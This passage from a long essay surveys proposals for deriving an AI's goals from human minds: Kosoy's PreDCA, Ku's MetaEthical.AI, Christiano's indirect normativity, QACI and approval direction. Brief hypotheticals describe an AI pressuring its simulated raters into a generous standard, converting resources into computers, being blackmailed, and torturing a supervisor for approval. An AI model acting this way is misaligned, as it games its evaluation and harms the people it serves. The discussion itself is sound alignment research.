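In her discussion with Christiano, Kosoy came closer to a construction than she had in 2014. She proposed training a program on artificial agents whose utility functions the programmers had chosen, until it could infer those functions from the agents' behaviour, and then showing it a human. Christiano objected that the artificial agents would have to be as sophisticated as people. He argued that an AI can tell that humans solve Sudoku puzzles even if it can't solve one the way a human does, so simple imitations wouldn't look human to it. He also expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could simulate anything even vaguely human. Kosoy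 replied that the training agents only need to be as complex as the AI's own model of a human, but Christiano didn't accept this.

A perfect brain simulator would resolve the part of his objection about realism. It would supply any amount of human behaviour, but that behaviour would not be labelled with the correct utility functions, which the training requires.

Kosoy told a group planning to work on PreDCA that she was fairly confident in the definition of $g$, but that her rule for choosing the utility function was a best guess after thinking about it for a short time. She believed some correct formula of this kind exists, and described two theorems that would make her more confident. One would show that an observer can infer an agent's utility function almost unambiguously when its agency score is high enough. The other would show that a better-informed AI that infers an agent's utility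 function and maximises it gets better results for the agent than the agent could get alone. She also advised the group to avoid practical implementations until the theory was much further along, because a competitive AI built on it could be dangerous.

The second theorem would be a real achievement, because its test of the function is whether an AI can safely maximise it. But both theorems concern agents that are very good at getting what they want. Kosoy expected the utility function of less capable agents to be somewhat ambiguous, and suggested that the AI could probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or cautiously. The woman's choice between fruit and cake falls within that ambiguity, and much of what people disagree about might too.

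## Deriving values from the causal structure of the brain

Kosoy's formula scores a goal mainly by how well an agent's behaviour serves it. June Ku, a programmer with a background in academic philosophy, instead looked for values in the causal processes inside the brain. In 2019 Ku released MetaEthical.AI, a program meant as a complete definition of an ethical goal for an AI, with a post called *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. (Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, and metasemantics is the study of what gives a thought its meaning.) Ku assumes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete, fine-grained causal model of the world, including every adult's brain. These assumptions are slightly stronger than the ones the 2014 commenter let Kosoy make, and Ku tried to write out every step that would follow from them.

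### From neurons to a decision algorithm

The program receives each brain as a causal Markov model. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the brain's present state and its inputs. "Causal" means that the model also covers interventions, so we can use it to work out what would happen if someone forced a neuron to fire. Ku takes this idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose causal models have an equation for each variable showing how it depends on its causes. In Armstrong's terms, all of this is white-box knowledge without labels.

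To add the labels, the program searches for a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of credences (degrees of belief), preferences and decisions. The algorithm has an ordinary utility function for deciding what to do, and higher-order utility functions for deciding what to value or how to decide. It also needs an implementation function $f$, which translates brain states into states of the algorithm. If $B$ is one step of the brain's activity and $D$ is one step of the algorithm, the requirement in simplified form is

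$$f(B(b)) = D(f(b))$$

for every brain state $b$. We can let the brain run for a moment and translate the result, or we can translate first and let the algorithm run. Both routes must give the same answer.

Many algorithms could pass this test. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku outlines how the program chooses among them:

1. The algorithm should compress the brain's causal rules, so that describing the brain through it takes far fewer bits than listing what every neuron does.
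2. Its credences should obey the laws of probability and fit the person's own picture of what causes what.
3. Its decisions should serve its preferences, including its higher-order ones.
4. It should explain as much of the brain as possible.

The last criterion matters because an algorithm that covered only the knee-jerk reflex would be short and perfectly coherent. It also counts against the labelling that worried Armstrong, in which the parts labelled as beliefs and preferences are just wires.

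### Why a rock doesn't run a mind

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that tests of this kind exclude almost nothing. Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. Now take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. We label every state that the rock passes through in the first minute "A", every state in the second minute "B", and so on. Under these labels the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does, and the same kind of labelling works for any machine without inputs. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implemented the word processor Wordstar. If Putnam and Searle were right, rocks would implement the woman's decision algorithm too, and an AI might have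 to take the preferences of rocks into account.

Chalmers answered that the labels describe only what the rock happened to do. A system that implements the machine must go from A to B whenever it is in a state labelled A, however it got there. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), a rock warms in the morning sun, and we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, like a logic gate whose output keeps reversing. In the evening, a rock at the same starting temperature might cool instead, so the rock doesn't implement the gate.

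Chalmers then found that very simple systems could meet even his stricter condition. A rock that contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone leaves it can meet the condition for every machine without inputs. Machines with inputs are harder to implement this way, but a system that records its inputs still implements every machine with the same outward behaviour. By that standard, a device that always outputs zero also counts as one that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. This standard would defeat Ku's project, because a brain's inner structure would add no information beyond its policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would apply again.

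So Chalmers required the states to have parts. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components, each component has its own physical region, and each changes in a way that depends on the others. A fake version with three components would have to copy the entire previous state into all three at every step. After 100 steps it would be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times its original size. No rock comes close to doing this, but Chalmers admitted that such a system is logically possible and that his definition needs another condition to exclude it.

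Ku combines Chalmers's account with Dennett's predictive view of goals. Requiring compression further guards against trivial implementations. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on "implement" any program if we pair each number with a step of the program, but the pairing only lists the steps. Pairing a rock's states with the steps of a decision algorithm would likewise compress nothing.

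Chalmers requires a person's beliefs and desires to occupy separate regions, but in a real brain they may share neurons. He thought a looser condition might work, since computers with virtual memory also break this one by storing the same item in different places at different times. But he showed that dropping the condition altogether would allow false implementations again.

A brain also implements many computations at once. Chalmers considered this harmless because each description of the brain is still objectively right or wrong. Shagrir argues that if one system can implement several automata at once, each of which would have a different mind, this undermines the idea that the right computation is enough for a mind. Extraction faces a more ordinary version of the problem, since two decision algorithms may both match the woman's brain but give different answers about whether she wants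 fruit or cake.

### Charity

Ku relies on the principle of charity to choose between algorithms like these. Philosophers developed the principle to explain how anyone could understand a stranger. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter with no dictionary who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The speaker looks at the rain and utters a word. It could mean "rain", or it could mean "sunshine" and the speaker could be mistaken about the weather. The interpreter can't work out the meanings without knowing the beliefs, or the beliefs without knowing the meanings. Davidson proposed assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, as the interpreter sees it. He thought this assumption was necessary, because if we interpreted a creature as wrong about nearly everything, we would have no reason to think it had beliefs at all.

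David Lewis's version is even closer to the extraction problem. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis's principle of charity is that we should interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, given his evidence and upbringing. A separate rationalisation principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.

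Ku's "charity" is mostly Lewis's second principle. It favours algorithms in which the woman acts sensibly on her preferences, but it doesn't directly limit what those preferences can be. If she had competently pursued a green kitchen all her life, then a green kitchen would count as what she wants. This keeps the designers' moral opinions out of the definition but removes some protection against absurd results.

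Charity excludes the account in which she wants the opposite of everything she goes after. But no fact in the brain record requires us to be charitable, so this is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said every method needs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) shows how much the result depends on it. The paper calls a system an "as-if agent" relative to a particular theory of rationality if the system's effects on the world are roughly what that theory would recommend, so the same brain is a different agent under a different theory. The woman acts rationally at midnight under a theory that permits a strong preference for immediate pleasure, but not under one that requires people to stick to their plans.

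Ku defended charity in a discussion of whether consciousness exists, arguing that we need a compelling reason to interpret people as talking falsely nearly all the time if we can instead interpret them as often speaking the truth. This argument justifies some charity but doesn't show how much. People do have biases, and an interpreter who is too charitable will treat each one as a preference, as Kosoy's formula tends to. Still, Ku's approach has an advantage over writing down biases by hand, because it replaces hundreds of separate decisions with one principle.

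### What her thoughts are about

At this stage, the decision algorithm is only a structure of symbols. One of them may have a high utility at midnight, but nothing yet connects it with cake. Ku starts from sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, so a sensation of sweetness stands for itself. Other thoughts get their meaning by combining these logically and causally. "Cake" might mean roughly "whatever causes this sweetness, this crumbly texture and this appearance".

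This gives Ku a way to meet one requirement for a usable utility function, that it rank outcomes in the world. If the woman reasons about the hidden causes of her sensations, attributing thoughts about causes to her explains her brain better than attributing thoughts about sensations alone. A convincing picture of fruit wouldn't satisfy her, because she wants the thing that normally causes such pictures.

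A commenter objected that the contents of a person's head can't determine what their desires are about. A thermostat's metal spring opens and closes a switch in the same way whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, a new superintelligence that first met a person with an electrode in a pleasure centre might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. Ku replied that thermostats probably refer only to their own sensory states, and that a mind refers to outside things by reasoning about them in the right way. The brain contains an intension, a rule that picks out a thing in each possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are different rules even though they may pick out exactly the same animals.

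The commenter accepted much of this and asked who the explanation is supposed to be better for. Someone who could predict every particle in the woman's brain would not need to attribute wants to her. The commenter would prefer to tell such a being, "model me according to my own standards for intentionality". That has some appeal, but those standards are also somewhere in the brain, so the AI would have to identify them before applying them.

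### Finding cake among the molecules

The woman's rule for cake must also refer to something when the AI describes her kitchen in terms of molecules. Peter de Blanc studied this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment, including the model's states and objects. When an agent replaces its ontology with a better one, a goal defined in the old ontology may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc suggested looking for a translation between the two models' states that makes the models behave as similarly as possible, then using it to assign utilities to states in the new model.

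This method can go wrong even in a very simple kitchen. Suppose the woman's model has two states, fruit on the plate (worth 1) and cake on the plate (worth 0), and her only action is to swap the food, which turns either state into the other. The AI's model has two arrangements of molecules, X and Y, and swapping also turns each into the other. The two models match perfectly whether X is translated as fruit and Y as cake or the other way around. An AI that picked the wrong translation would serve her cake whenever she wanted fruit.

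Adding a second action, tasting, distinguishes between the translations. If tasting Y produces the sensation that she associates with cake, only the first translation still fits. Ku's sense data constrain the translation in this way.

Suppose the AI can also make Z, a dessert with no sugar that looks and tastes exactly like cake. Z passes every test for cake that the woman has ever used, so the best translation gives it a utility of 0. But if she gave up cake because of the sugar, eating Z may not break her vow. Her old model never distinguished the two desserts, so comparing structures can't show whether she would count Z as cake. The program would have to find the answer elsewhere in her brain, for example in her reasons for making the vow.

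Ku's first version assumes the AI already has an ontology of the world, perhaps from an oracle or its own investigations. Another reader of the project wondered how the program would handle people whose ideas don't match anything real, since the closest structural match might not be what they mean. Suppose the woman avoids cake because she thinks it contains "toxins", and no substance does everything she thinks toxins do. If the program accepts only perfect matches, "toxins" refers to nothing, and her preference for avoiding them disappears. If it accepts approximate ones, sugar and lead might both qualify, and somebody has to decide how close a match must be.

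Ku's remarks about consciousness suggest a reply. If scientists discover that consciousness is very different from what people imagined, the charitable conclusion is that people were talking about something real but were wrong about some of its features. We could treat "toxins" the same way. Ku also hopes that a developed version of the theory could work out when people ought to revise a concept. But to do that, the theory would need a correct account of "ought", which it has to get from people's concepts.

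### What she should value by her own standards

The decision algorithm, with its symbols interpreted, represents what the woman wants now. Ku aims for a "rational utility function", the one the woman's algorithm would reach "if it were to make more optimal decisions while avoiding unrelated distortions of value". These decisions are about what to value, and her own higher-order preferences determine which are best, so the program could identify a bad desire without a list of good ones.

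The cake example is a fair test of this. Three accounts fit her actions. She may want fruit and fail to choose it at midnight, want cake and fail to choose it at noon, or want different things at different hours and never fail. The third account is the most charitable, because every choice serves the preference she has at the time. If we applied charity only to her actions, we would conclude that she never lapses.

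But her preferences change between noon and midnight, and the program can use her higher-order preferences to evaluate the change. These can't be inferred from her meals alone. Suppose the record covers ten other occasions when she had to decide which of two desires to keep, such as when she gave up smoking. If on nine of them she kept the desire she expected to stand by the next morning, the principle of charity supports attributing that standard to her and treating her midnight preference as the lapse. If she usually kept the desire she enjoyed more, the vow is the lapse.

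The evidence might also be much less clear. At midnight she may well tell herself that life is short, and the program has to classify this thought as either one of her standards or an excuse. If her ten decisions split evenly, the program can interpret only one half of them charitably.

Ku originally tried to extract people's standards and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy for this. The revised program simulates every possible continuation of the person and combines the utility functions those continuations end up with. A continuation gets more weight if it follows the person's higher-order standards well, if it is likely, and if it remains recognisably the same person (Ku calls this last factor agential identity). The table gives an invented example in which we multiply the three factors.

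| What happens to the woman | Follows her standards | Still herself | Likelihood | Weight | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She decides that keeping vows matters | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.216 | fruit |
| She decides that she worried too much about cake | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.252 | cake |
| A strict diet group wins her over | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.018 | fruit |

Cake wins by 0.252 to 0.234. But if we decide that the diet group changes her less than we thought, and raise the 0.3 in the third row to 0.7, fruit wins by 0.258 to 0.252.

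Finally, the program restates each person's function in terms of outcomes in the world and looks for a compromise between people, which Ku compares to a centre of gravity. In the first version, the functions only ranked outcomes. A commenter pointed out that a ranking can't determine whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst, and Ku agreed to rank lotteries instead. The commenter also noticed that the compromise depends on the ontology. For example, if the AI lists chocolate cake and lemon cake as separate outcomes, a fruit lover and a cake lover disagree about two comparisons instead of one, so their rankings are further apart even though neither person's tastes have changed.

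### Distortions and status games

In the online comments on *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a reader asked how the program could tell a distortion from a value, since what counts as a bias in one person may be a taste in another. The reader added that distortions might account for much of what makes people different. Ku defined a distortion as any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. Ku expects noise, bias and mere association to qualify, but the definition doesn't list them. Ku also doesn't expect everyone to end up with the same values. People's standards probably overlap only in part, and even a shared standard can take a person's present state into account.

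By this definition, the diet group distorts the woman's values if it wins her over with flattery, but not if it gives her arguments that she recognises as good by her own standards. The distinction is clear enough, but most conversions involve both flattery and argument.

Wei Dai, who has written extensively about philosophical problems in alignment, raised a harder case after Ku's 2021 talk on the project. He suggested that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views very underdetermined, and that much of the rest comes from their surroundings, especially the status games they play. Some of those games make people want to freeze their moral views and stop reflecting. Ku replied that such influences are no problem for the theory because it follows only the paths on which people reason correctly from their norms. Opinions and conscious desires count for little unless a person's deeper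 standards support them.

This reply works if status games affect people's opinions but not their standards. But a group can also teach its members that loyal people don't reconsider. If the woman has adopted that as a standard, the program will count her later doubts as distortions. Ku accepts that people can criticise a standard only by appealing to another standard or to that standard itself, so a person with enough bad standards may be unable to correct them.

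Ku also argued that biases are a bigger problem for Christiano's proposal to simulate a person thinking the question through, because the simulation includes the person's biases as well as their reasoning. But Ku's revised program also simulates whole people, so its advantage is smaller than this argument suggests. It relies on the weights to keep biased continuations from deciding the result.

### How much of the code has run

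Ku wrote the definition in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, because a program leaves less room for vagueness than an essay. The main procedure takes a model of the world and a set of brain models. It finds the decision algorithm that each brain implements, works out each person's rational values and returns a utility function for the AI. This definition is far more complete than Kosoy's from 2014.

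One reader expected the code to include steps that nobody knows how to carry out, such as mapping "each brain to its rational self's values". Ku asked which specific function couldn't be computed. The only one Ku knew of was the calculation of description length, which a finite approximation could replace. The remaining steps would finish eventually, but Ku described their complexity as possibly "super-duper exponentially exponential". Even a brain of ten neurons, each either on or off, has 1,024 possible states. Those states can be mapped to the states of a four-state decision algorithm in about $10^{616}$ ways, and the program would have to consider many algorithms.

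When Ku introduced the project, about 42% of its procedures had automated tests, mostly simple tests of the easier procedures. The tests uncovered bugs, most of them minor, and Ku expected to find more. Nobody can run the whole program on a human brain, and Ku noted that code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on existing machines. Ku thinks of the project as scaffolding in which others could replace any component with a better philosophical theory, and hopes the replaced components will prove approximately right, like Newtonian mechanics, rather than fundamentally wrong, like phlogiston.

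A practical AI would use ordinary data about people to approximate what Ku's definition specifies, so any mistake in the definition would carry over to the AI. Programmers usually find mistakes by running a program and noticing that the output looks wrong, but Ku's program has never produced a utility function to check.

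## Letting the simulated person work out the answer

Ku's program has to specify what makes one change of mind better than another. Two years before the LessWrong exchange, Paul Christiano had suggested leaving that question to the person. He would give a simulated copy of the person a very long time to think, and have the AI pursue whatever the copy decided on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of plan indirect normativity, because the designers describe a process for finding the right goal instead of describing the goal. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is another such plan, but he left its central step open. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano tried to define the whole process precisely. He claimed that the result was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions,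 but he didn't think it was an adequate way to control an AI.

### From a recording to a goal

The first part of the definition specifies the person. Researchers record a real person in high resolution, and the definition refers to the simplest system that matches the data, according to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The simplest system is the one with the shortest description. Simplicity can't separate values from biases, but Christiano needs it only to find a system that predicts the person.

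In the forum discussion *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano argued that this step is easier because minds are fragile. A slightly wrong model of a person soon makes a wrong prediction, so observations quickly rule it out. He also thought that later ideas had mostly superseded this part of the proposal. In the 2014 thought experiment we can skip this step, because we already have a simulator.

The second part describes the copy's surroundings. The copy has a computer of enormous power and can use it to run further copies, who might divide up the work, check one another and build better tools for thinking. They take as long as they need. Using the simulator, we can write the whole process as

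$$a_t = H(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = E(a_1, \dots, a_t), \qquad U = a_T,$$

where $H$ is the simulator, $E$ is a program for the surroundings, $o_t$ is what the copy sees and hears at step $t$, and $a_t$ is what the copy does. The answer that the copy submits at the last step, $T$, is $U$. Since $H$ and $E$ are definite programs, $U$ is a definite mathematical object, even if nobody ever computes it. Christiano called this "explicit" extrapolation, because it follows what a person would actually do in a favourable environment.

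The copy might submit a utility function over outcomes. In another version, the copy works out or reviews what the AI did and submits only a rating from −1 to 1, and the AI tries to get a high rating. The answer doesn't have to describe the person's values. For example, a copy who concluded that nobody should build a maximiser could submit a function that rewards the AI for turning itself into something better.

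### Acting on a verdict that nobody has computed

An AI could pursue this goal by acting on estimates of what it can't compute, as Kosoy later proposed for the goal in her own proposal. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of Christiano's proposal, compares $U$ to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. The prime number theorem gives a good estimate of that number, since it implies that about one in $9 \times 10^{29}$ of the numbers below the limit is prime. An AI would have to estimate the outcome of a long deliberation from what it knows about people, because no theorem describes that outcome.

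Suppose the AI is deciding what to put in the woman's kitchen, and thinks there is a 60% chance that her copy would decide she should keep her vow. Fruit is worth 1 if the copy would decide that way and 0 otherwise, and cake is worth the reverse. Letting her do her own shopping is worth 0.7 in both cases. Fruit has an expected value of 0.6, cake 0.4 and her own shopping 0.7, so the AI lets her shop until it is more than 70% sure what the copy would decide. It can also ask her questions, since whatever it learns about her is evidence about her copy.

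This caution depends on the AI understanding the definition well enough to guess sensibly from the start. The AI would also value better guesses, so it might convert much of the world into computers to improve them. It would have a reason to stop if it foresaw that the copy would be horrified by this, but it would have to foresee that before doing most of the computing.

### What the designers still decide

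Christiano's method lets the woman's simulated copy handle problems that a brain record and a simulator alone leave unsolved. Nobody has to divide her policy into a planner and a reward function. If she once took cake in the dark thinking it was fruit, her copy can say so. The copy can notice and resolve circular preferences, and can study an unfamiliar situation for years before judging it. It can also learn enough physics to state its answer in terms of the world instead of its own sensations.

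The method still needs the normative assumption that the copy's answer represents the woman's values and isn't just something she would do in very odd circumstances. This one assumption replaces a long list of biases and is easier to accept.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that the proposal's details hide many more value judgements. Hungry people can be less charitable and think less clearly, so a designer might build a copy that never gets hungry. But the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of what makes people care about others. If the woman's copy never feels hungry at midnight, it may see no reason to choose the cake, and the designer will have chosen fruit without meaning to. The designers also have to choose whose brain to copy. The essay argues that the proposal replaces the question of what is right with the question of how long to run the simulation,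 which nobody has good intuitions about.

That last point is probably too strong. People know a fair amount about what helps someone think, such as sleep, books, honest critics and freedom from threats, and they can agree on much of it even when they disagree about ethics. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical.ai with questions from Stuart*, Wei Dai said he liked that Christiano's design was more agnostic about metaethics than Ku's. If Ku's theory of moral claims is wrong, the AI's goal will be wrong too, whereas a copy with centuries to think could find and correct a similar error.

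### Does the definition pick out the person?

Before he published the proposal, Christiano described a serious difficulty with this kind of definition in *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011). The difficulty comes from the rule that the simplest system matching the data is taken to be the person. If the universe follows simple laws, the shortest matching program may simulate the whole universe and then point to the person's head. A detailed model of her brain might take $10^{15}$ bits, while the laws of physics and a pointer might take only thousands. The shorter program describes what she did in the real world, but it doesn't automatically describe what she would do in an imaginary room with an imaginary computer.

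The shortest program might also describe someone other than the woman. If a powerful agent somewhere were simulating the recording session, it could reproduce all the recorded data perfectly, then give answers of its own choosing once the deliberation began. No recording could distinguish it from the woman, and if its program were even one bit shorter than hers, it would satisfy the definition instead. Christiano considered modified measures of complexity that might deal with some versions of the problem, but no general solution was apparent.

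Someone who built the simulator from a brain scan would mostly avoid this problem, because engineers could open the program and see that it models neurons. The 2014 premises therefore help Christiano more than they helped Kosoy, since they supply the component Christiano found hardest to define and let the designers choose the surroundings.

### Pressure from the AI

If the copies rate the AI by working out what it will do, the AI can influence them through its choices. An AI that wants a high rating could behave in a way that persuades the copies, when they study it closely, to adopt an absurdly generous standard. It would not need to send them a message, because it would know that they were going to model its behaviour.

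One remedy is to isolate the deliberation from the AI. The simulated environment takes no input from the AI, and the copies submit their answer without considering how the AI might respond to it. But the copies have enough computing power to model the AI, and they may need to do so to find out what a proposed goal would lead it to do. They therefore have to follow a rule against modeling it until they understand the danger well enough to relax the rule. They would at least have time to do this, which the real woman would not have if a clever AI were talking to her.

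The forum thread *An argument against indirect normativity* raises the possibility that distant agents could take control of such an AI through blackmail. One participant accepted that blackmail is a danger, but replied that it also threatens AIs whose goals people specify directly. If so, the danger is not a reason to prefer specifying goals directly.

### Centuries in a simulated room

Nobody has lived for 300 years, and we don't know what that much thinking would do to a person. The copies might become obsessed with a bad idea, persecute those who doubt it, or edit themselves until they no longer care about anything the woman cares about. Running more copies offers limited protection because they all begin with the same blind spots. There may also be a minimum level of good sense below which extra time doesn't help, and nobody knows what it is.

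The copies would know about these dangers from the start, so they could work in short shifts, keep an untouched early copy to review later conclusions, and forbid self-editing until they understood it. Designers could also settle the most important questions about values first and leave only technical problems to the copies, since people have more reason to trust their present values than those of a simulated successor centuries later. But then the designers would have to do much of the work the proposal was meant to spare them.

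A sane deliberation could still reach the wrong answer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* warns that the copies may settle on a utility function that is better than similar alternatives and mistake it for the best one. Even a function close to the right one could be dangerous in a maximiser. The essay considers it possible that careful thinkers could tell where the best answer lies from any point in their search, but not certain enough to bet the future on.

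The woman can't easily check her copy's verdict. If the copy reports after 300 years that the vow was silly, she may decide that the copy is wiser than she is, or that it has become someone else. She can choose to treat its opinion as authoritative, but nothing about the simulation requires her to.

Running the copy may also be cruel, because a detailed simulation of a person might be conscious, and this one could spend centuries lonely or frightened before someone switched it off. Anyone who owned the woman's simulator and reset it after every question would already face the same problem. A participant in the *Superintelligence 21* discussion raised this worry, calling it "mind crime", about a plan of Bostrom's to have an AI work out what AIs elsewhere in the universe would value. Defining $U$ harms nobody, and an AI might make rough estimates without simulating a whole mind, but forbidding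 detailed simulations would rule out the most accurate method, which is to run the deliberation in full.

### The noon copy and the midnight copy

Suppose we start one copy of the woman at noon and another at midnight. The noon copy thinks she should keep the vow, and the midnight copy thinks she should eat the cake. To see what long deliberation might do, assume each copy has a 2% chance of changing her mind in any simulated year.

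| Simulated years | Chance that the noon copy favours the vow | Chance that the midnight copy favours the vow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 50 | 56% | 44% |
| 100 | 51% | 49% |

After a century, the starting point hardly matters, but the two answers are about equally likely, and which one the designers get depends on the year in which they stop the simulation. More time helps only if the copies are finding good reasons that favour one side. If each copy had a 3.5% chance per year of being persuaded to favour the vow and a 0.5% chance of being persuaded to favour the cake, each would end up with about an 88% chance of favouring the vow.

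Now suppose that each year a copy has a 2% chance of changing sides, whichever side it is on, and a 1% chance of deciding never to reopen the question. The noon copy then has a 60% chance of settling permanently on the vow and the midnight copy a 40% chance, and running the simulation longer won't close that gap.

The two copies could also meet and negotiate. They might agree on fruit during the week and cake on Saturdays, which would be a more sensible answer than most of the extraction methods give. But the terms would depend on what happens if they fail to agree, and the designers would have to decide that.

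### QACI: a question, an interval and an answer

Tamsin Leake, of the alignment research group Orthogonal, proposed a later version called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). In QACI, the AI's goal depends on what a real person would have written if they had received a different question. Leake offered it as an alternative to PreDCA because it was hard to predict whether PreDCA's mathematics would pick out the intended part of the user's mind. *An Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* presents the reasons for QACI and its mathematics as a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series.

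The procedure works roughly as follows.

1. A person receives a long and distinctive computer file, which serves as the question. Over a fixed interval, such as a week, the person writes another file, which serves as the answer. The files mark the beginning and end of the interval in the real world.
2. The AI considers many hypotheses about the world and looks for the question file in each. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a "carver" function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else.
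3. The AI replaces the original question with a new one and leaves everything else in that world unchanged.
4. It works out what would have happened during the interval and reads the answer file from the result.
5. An answer can call for further questions. The person might write half an argument and ask for the next version of themselves to continue it, so thousands of separate weeks can form one long deliberation. The last answer determines the AI's goal.

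QACI needs no brain scan, because the person is part of the world that the AI is modelling. Orthogonal considers a file an easier target than something like a diamond, which the AI would have to define in whatever physics turns out to be true. If the person in the interval wanted to fill the universe with diamonds, QACI would produce that goal as well. This would give the person a great deal of power. Orthogonal doesn't mind, because the plan is meant to carry out that person's values, but other people might object.

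Most ways of carving up a world will be wrong and return meaningless answers. The hope is that the correct ones agree with one another, while the wrong ones give many different answers. Suppose correct carvings have only 1% of the total weight, and the other 99% is spread evenly over a million meaningless answers. The correct answer then has about 10,000 times the weight of any other.

This fails if many wrong carvings return the same answer. Suppose the question file also exists on a backup drive that nobody opens. Changing the backup doesn't affect what the person reads, so a carving that locates the backup always returns the original answer. If such carvings have 3% of the weight and the correct ones have 1%, the AI will conclude that the person gives the same reply to every question. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan*, a list of the project's posts, has a separate heading for the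 "blob location problem", where a blob is a piece of data such as the question file.

The short intervals protect the person's sanity, since no version has to think for more than a week. However, the notes that each version leaves for the next can pass on errors. If one week in a thousand introduced a serious error that later versions never caught, a deliberation of 1,000 weeks would have only a 37% chance of avoiding all such errors. Three versions could vote on each step, but identical versions given the same question in the same world would make the same mistake. For voting to help, they would have to see the question in different forms.

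QACI also restricts the person's moods more than Christiano's proposal does. In a centuries-long simulation, the woman would live through many noons and midnights. If the QACI interval were one hour at noon, every version of her would have just made the vow, and none would feel the midnight craving. A week-long interval would include both, but she would still have to submit her answer at a particular hour.

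Leake and Persson defined the goal mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. Using the definition would still require an AI that can pursue a formal goal of this kind, and evidence that the carvings find the right file in a realistic model of the world.

### Doing without a utility function

If designers trust a simulated person to write a utility function, they could skip the function and ask the person what to do next. Christiano has argued for a version of this. *Superintelligence 21* quotes his example of Arthur, an AI whose overseer is a human called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this design approval-directed, and in most situations he expected it to bring the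 benefits of a goal-directed AI while being easier to define and less sensitive to errors.

In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano writes the two options as functions. $U(w)$ is how good he would judge a possible world $w$ to be after an idealised process of reflection, and $U'(a)$ is how good he would judge an action $a$ to be after the same process. An AI that uses $U$ needs a theory of how its actions affect the world and a probability for every world that might result. With $U'$, the person can work these out during the reflection, so the designers don't have to commit to a theory beforehand.

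Judging an action may also be easier than judging a world. A whole possible future is enormous, and the woman might have to become a very different person to evaluate it, but she already understands what it means to buy a cake. She needs to foresee an action's consequences to rate it well, but Christiano answered that the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI. If an action has a hidden benefit that she would like, that benefit can't affect the AI's choice unless the AI can predict that she would like it.

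The approach makes the AI somewhat less capable. If Hugh considered each of Arthur's chess moves only briefly, Arthur would play the moves that look good to Hugh and lose to a better player. Giving Hugh more time and help reduces this weakness but makes his ratings harder to predict. An AI that searches millions of actions for the highest predicted rating may also find one that looks good to Hugh but isn't.

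One member of the *Superintelligence 21* reading group argued that an AI trained on a supervisor's approval might torture the supervisor to get it. Others replied that if the AI treats the supervisor's words as evidence about something else it cares about, forcing the supervisor to say "friendly" only spoils the evidence. This reply works if the AI has learned to care about that other thing and not about the words. Having the AI predict the judgement of a sealed simulation helps, because hurting the real Hugh would not change what the simulated Hugh decides.

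Christiano also admitted that he couldn't predict how advanced AIs would work internally. They may not simply list actions and pick the best one, since they also have to decide what to think about. If maximising expected utility over possible worlds turns out to be the most useful way to organise such a system, ratings of single actions may not be a satisfactory substitute. Approval also doesn't help anyone who already has a maximiser and needs a utility function to put in it.

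Consulting the woman case by case makes each mistake smaller because she can change her answer the next day. But the AI still has to choose which version of her to consult. If it always asks her as she is at that moment, it will buy a cake every midnight and throw the leftovers away every noon, with her approval both times. If it first gives a copy of her a week to think, the copy may notice the waste and choose a rule for the kitchen, provided she still thinks the rule is good at the hour when she has to answer.

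## Looking for value signals in the brain

None of the methods described so far relies on what neuroscientists have found in real brains. In 2014, Armstrong doubted that the brain contains a hidden box with a utility function inside. By then, researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, had spent about 15 years reporting signals that looked rather like a utility function. If they were right, a brain record might already contain the function's values, and someone would only need to find and copy them.

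### Monkeys choosing drinks

The best-known evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006, *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*) recorded single neurons there while monkeys chose between two drinks in varying amounts. When the drinks were water and Kool-Aid, for example, the offers ranged from one drop of the less popular drink against two of the other to ten drops of the less popular drink against one of the other.

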